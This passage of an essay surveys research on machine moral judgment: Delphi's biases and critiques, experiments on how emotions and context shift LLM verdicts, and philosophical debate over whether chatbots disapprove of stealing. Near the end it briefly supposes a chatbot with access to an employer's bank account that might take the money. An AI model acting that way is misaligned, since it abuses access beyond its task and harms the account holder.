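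To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "Poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these, most often when the statement was about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rejection rate fell to 0.2%. They suggest the difference reflects a gap between the world as it is and the world people want. "Have the right" can also simply describe what the law or custom allows.

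The crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and American, and Delphi's verdicts showed little knowledge of some other cultures. Its verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "It is normal", although people there consider it unclean.

The researchers had hoped that learning from many people's examples would reduce the need to rely on their own moral views. But to correct Delphi's worst mistakes, they had to decide which mistakes mattered. In one version, they collected new judgements on topics such as race and gender. In another, they added rules such as "Do not kill" and looked for the verdict that fitted best with both the rules and Delphi's answers to related queries. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The rules improved accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged trick queries, but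 reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary examples. The researchers say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

### A survey that speaks like a judge

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better data would not solve the main problem. At best, a model like Delphi approximates what one group of people would have said at one time. Its developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, but "It's wrong" is an instruction about what not to do rather than a description of anyone's opinion.

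This affects how the developers should treat disagreement. They had advertised the diversity of their crowdworkers' judgements as a strength. A survey can record that some people approve of an action and others condemn it, but someone who does both contradicts herself. Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average opinion as correct. Prejudice against Roma is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on people's judgements there could inherit it.

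They add that estimating morality from a crowd, as if it were the weight of an ox, is a category error, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can verify. A realist can reject this, but another of their objections doesn't depend on any theory of what moral words mean. Societies improve their moral views through argument, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible for a verdict.

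Some of this criticism is about wording. If the answer had been "Most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", readers could have decided how much the crowdworkers' opinion mattered. Even that wording would sometimes have been misleading, because some of the verdicts weren't moral ones. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad". Drinking it may make the person ill, but it isn't immoral.

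### What newer models pick up

General-purpose chatbots now give moral verdicts too, usually with reasons. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. An undergraduate had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4 had produced the other. The researchers had picked the students' best answers. Without knowing the sources, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. But people can admire an explanation whatever produced it, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 judged any act to be wrong.

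Other researchers have changed the details of a situation to see what the verdicts depend on. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 situations about which people's moral views differ. One situation was "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter", which the narrator did either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

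The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. In one group, someone expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner, which is reasonable if it is their anniversary but not if her reason is that she cheated on him. All four claims in a group got the same emotion. The last column shows how often the unreasonable claims then ranked above the reasonable ones.

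| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive / negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
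| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The 20% comes from one small model, and the most capable models reversed the order far less often. The experiment also differs from the disgust studies on people because the emotion belongs to the narrator, so it doesn't show that a model has feelings and reads them into acts.

Some of the changes in rating may be reasonable. Remorse tended to raise ratings although it is a negative emotion. Hume thought that people judge acts as signs of character, and remorse about a doubtful act suggests a better character than pride in it. The reversals are harder to defend, because an emotion shared by all four claims seems to give no reason to prefer the unreasonable ones.

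Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, but they asked only four people, who rated 100 situations. Negative emotions slightly raised the average rating, from 3.82 to 4.07. One of the four showed the pattern typical of the models, so a larger group might give a different result.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone can do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers then changed the descriptions by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with "your family".

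In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it when the description changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, whose answers moved in the same direction. But spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models and the smallest on the people, who responded most when strangers were replaced with relatives.

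Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals but responded fairly similarly to the added benefits and suffering. So a high score on a fixed list of situations, like Delphi's, is weak evidence of how a model will respond when the details change.

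None of these changes is clearly irrelevant, though. Many people think they may do more for their own family than for strangers, while Hume would say that a fair judge corrects for such closeness. How sensitive a verdict should be to such changes is itself a moral question.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from someone's choices. The Deep Value Benchmark, which Ashkinaze and colleagues published in 2025, shows models a user who always prefers, for example, a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. It then swaps the pairing, so that the formal option promotes justice and the informal one avoids harm. On average, nine models followed the value rather than the wording in only about 30% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The user's earlier choices could reflect either preference, but most people would expect someone to care more about harm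 than about formal wording.

### Does a chatbot disapprove of stealing?

For an expressivist, a system that only predicts that people would call a theft wrong has not judged it wrong. It would also need a state that guides action, such as disapproval or a plan. The website version of Delphi seems to have had no such state, since it only answered queries. But as Jiang and colleagues mention, other researchers have used Delphi to steer AI systems away from harmful actions in text-based games, where its output affects what the AI player does. Whether a system has an action-guiding state may therefore depend on what engineers connect it to as well as how they train it.

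Chatbots trained with a reward are a more interesting case. Suppose Rosa asks one to help her take another £200. It refuses, tells her that this would be wrong, and suggests asking for an advance on her wages. It also has access to her employer's bank account but leaves the money alone. Training has given the chatbot a stable tendency to keep people's money where it belongs. This tendency looks more like Anscombe's shopping list than the detective's record.

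The chatbot may feel nothing, which is a problem for an emotivist but not obviously for Gibbard, who appealed to plans. Lu helps expressivists somewhat by distinguishing intentions from desires and feelings. Someone can intend to keep a promise out of a sense of duty without feeling much like keeping it. Lu thinks an AI could likewise commit itself to a course of action for a moral reason without having any desires.

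Lu also argues that a machine could reason about morals even if moral sentences don't state facts, because non-cognitivists can account for moral reasoning either with a logic of attitudes like Blackburn's or by calling moral sentences true in a thin sense. This argument is only as strong as the expressivists' answers to Geach, but if it works for people, it would work for machines too.

However, Lu denies that current language models reason morally at all. On Lu's account, an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it met three conditions:

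- It can work out which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that others have given it.
- It intends to do what is right because of principles it has worked out.
- It can examine its principles and revise them when they conflict.

Lu thinks today's models produce moral sentences by predicting the next piece of text, and that training with rewards doesn't amount to moral reflection. A military drone that learns in simulations not to kill medics gets better at earning points without revising any moral view. On this account, Rosa's chatbot leaves the money alone because of what its designers rewarded, so the ethics are the designers' and not the chatbot's.

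The first condition seems too strict. The girl who worked out that she shouldn't pull the cat's tail was reasoning morally even if she got her principle from her father. Praise and punishment probably helped her learn it, too. So the fact that a disposition came from rewards doesn't by itself show that it isn't a moral attitude.

Lu's own comparison with board games supports this. Lu thinks people were right not to credit the chess computer Deep Blue with insight into chess, because it relied on massive search and human-supplied rules. But Lu finds it hard to deny such insight to AlphaGo, which discovered new strategies in Go, even though it simply chose the moves most likely to win. If a system trained to win can come to understand Go, it takes more argument to show that a system trained on human approval can't come to have moral attitudes.

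Many chatbots now write out their reasoning in steps before they answer. Lu warns against taking these steps at face value, citing research that found only a weak correlation between correct steps and correct final answers. Sauter and Schirmer found that letting models reason first made only a marginal difference to the results. But people sometimes invent reasons too, like the participants under hypnosis who decided that the student Dan was up to something.

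Other writers disagree with Lu or approach the matter differently. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of "commonsense moral reasoning". Talat and colleagues objected to such language because they think language models mimic people without understanding or intending anything. Klincewicz and Frank asked what someone must assume in order to accept a machine's moral advice. Their least demanding answer was a kind of fictionalism, which holds that moral sentences make claims but that there are no moral facts. On this view the adviser needs no motivation, so someone can use a chatbot's advice without settling whether the chatbot disapproves of anything. Lu replies that this doesn't make fictionalism the correct theory of the machine's own ethics, because the machine doesn't have any ethics yet.

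Lu also argues that familiar theories would fit future machines badly even if the machines met all three conditions. Emotivists explain moral judgments in terms of emotions, and many expressivists in terms of desires, but such a machine might have neither. Cognitivists face a similar problem if it has no beliefs in the human sense. A theory based on plans looks more promising, since Lu already allows the machine to have intentions. But Gibbard explained "wrong" through norms for guilt and resentment, and a chatbot could plan never to steal without accepting any norms about feelings. An expressivist could answer that people can accept norms for feelings they never have, as when someone who is never jealous thinks that jealousy sometimes makes sense.

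Guiding action isn't enough to make a state one of disapproval. A thermostat has a state that makes the room warmer, but it doesn't disapprove of the cold. Rosa's chatbot is more like a person because it can give reasons, apply the same rule to new cases and draw conclusions from it. The experiments bear on this comparison, because if mentioning the narrator's mood can make a model rank an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one, the model hardly has a settled plan about such claims. This is a bigger problem for Llama-3.1-8B than for GPT-5.1.

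The chatbot's words and its behaviour might also have separate causes. Perhaps it produces "Stealing is wrong" because raters liked such sentences, and leaves money alone because of some other part of its training, or perhaps it takes the money. The sentence then wouldn't express a state that guides action, just as the tax cheat's remark that cheating is wrong doesn't. Chatbots can also play characters with different moral views, as the copies of GPT-4 did in Dale and Saad's parliament. An expressivist who says that a chatbot's moral sentences express attitudes has to explain why the chatbot isn't just playing a character when it produces them.

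Researchers could test whether a chatbot's moral verdicts and its behaviour have a common cause. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and by strengthening or weakening it they could make the model's verdicts more or less sensitive to context. A similar experiment could look for whatever produces the sentence "Stealing is wrong", weaken it, and check whether a chatbot with access to a bank account becomes more likely to take money. If only the sentences changed, it would be hard to argue that they express a state that guides the chatbot's behaviour. If the behaviour changed too, an expressivist would have some reason to say that the chatbot disapproves of stealing, although Lu could still say that the disapproval belongs to the chatbot's designers.
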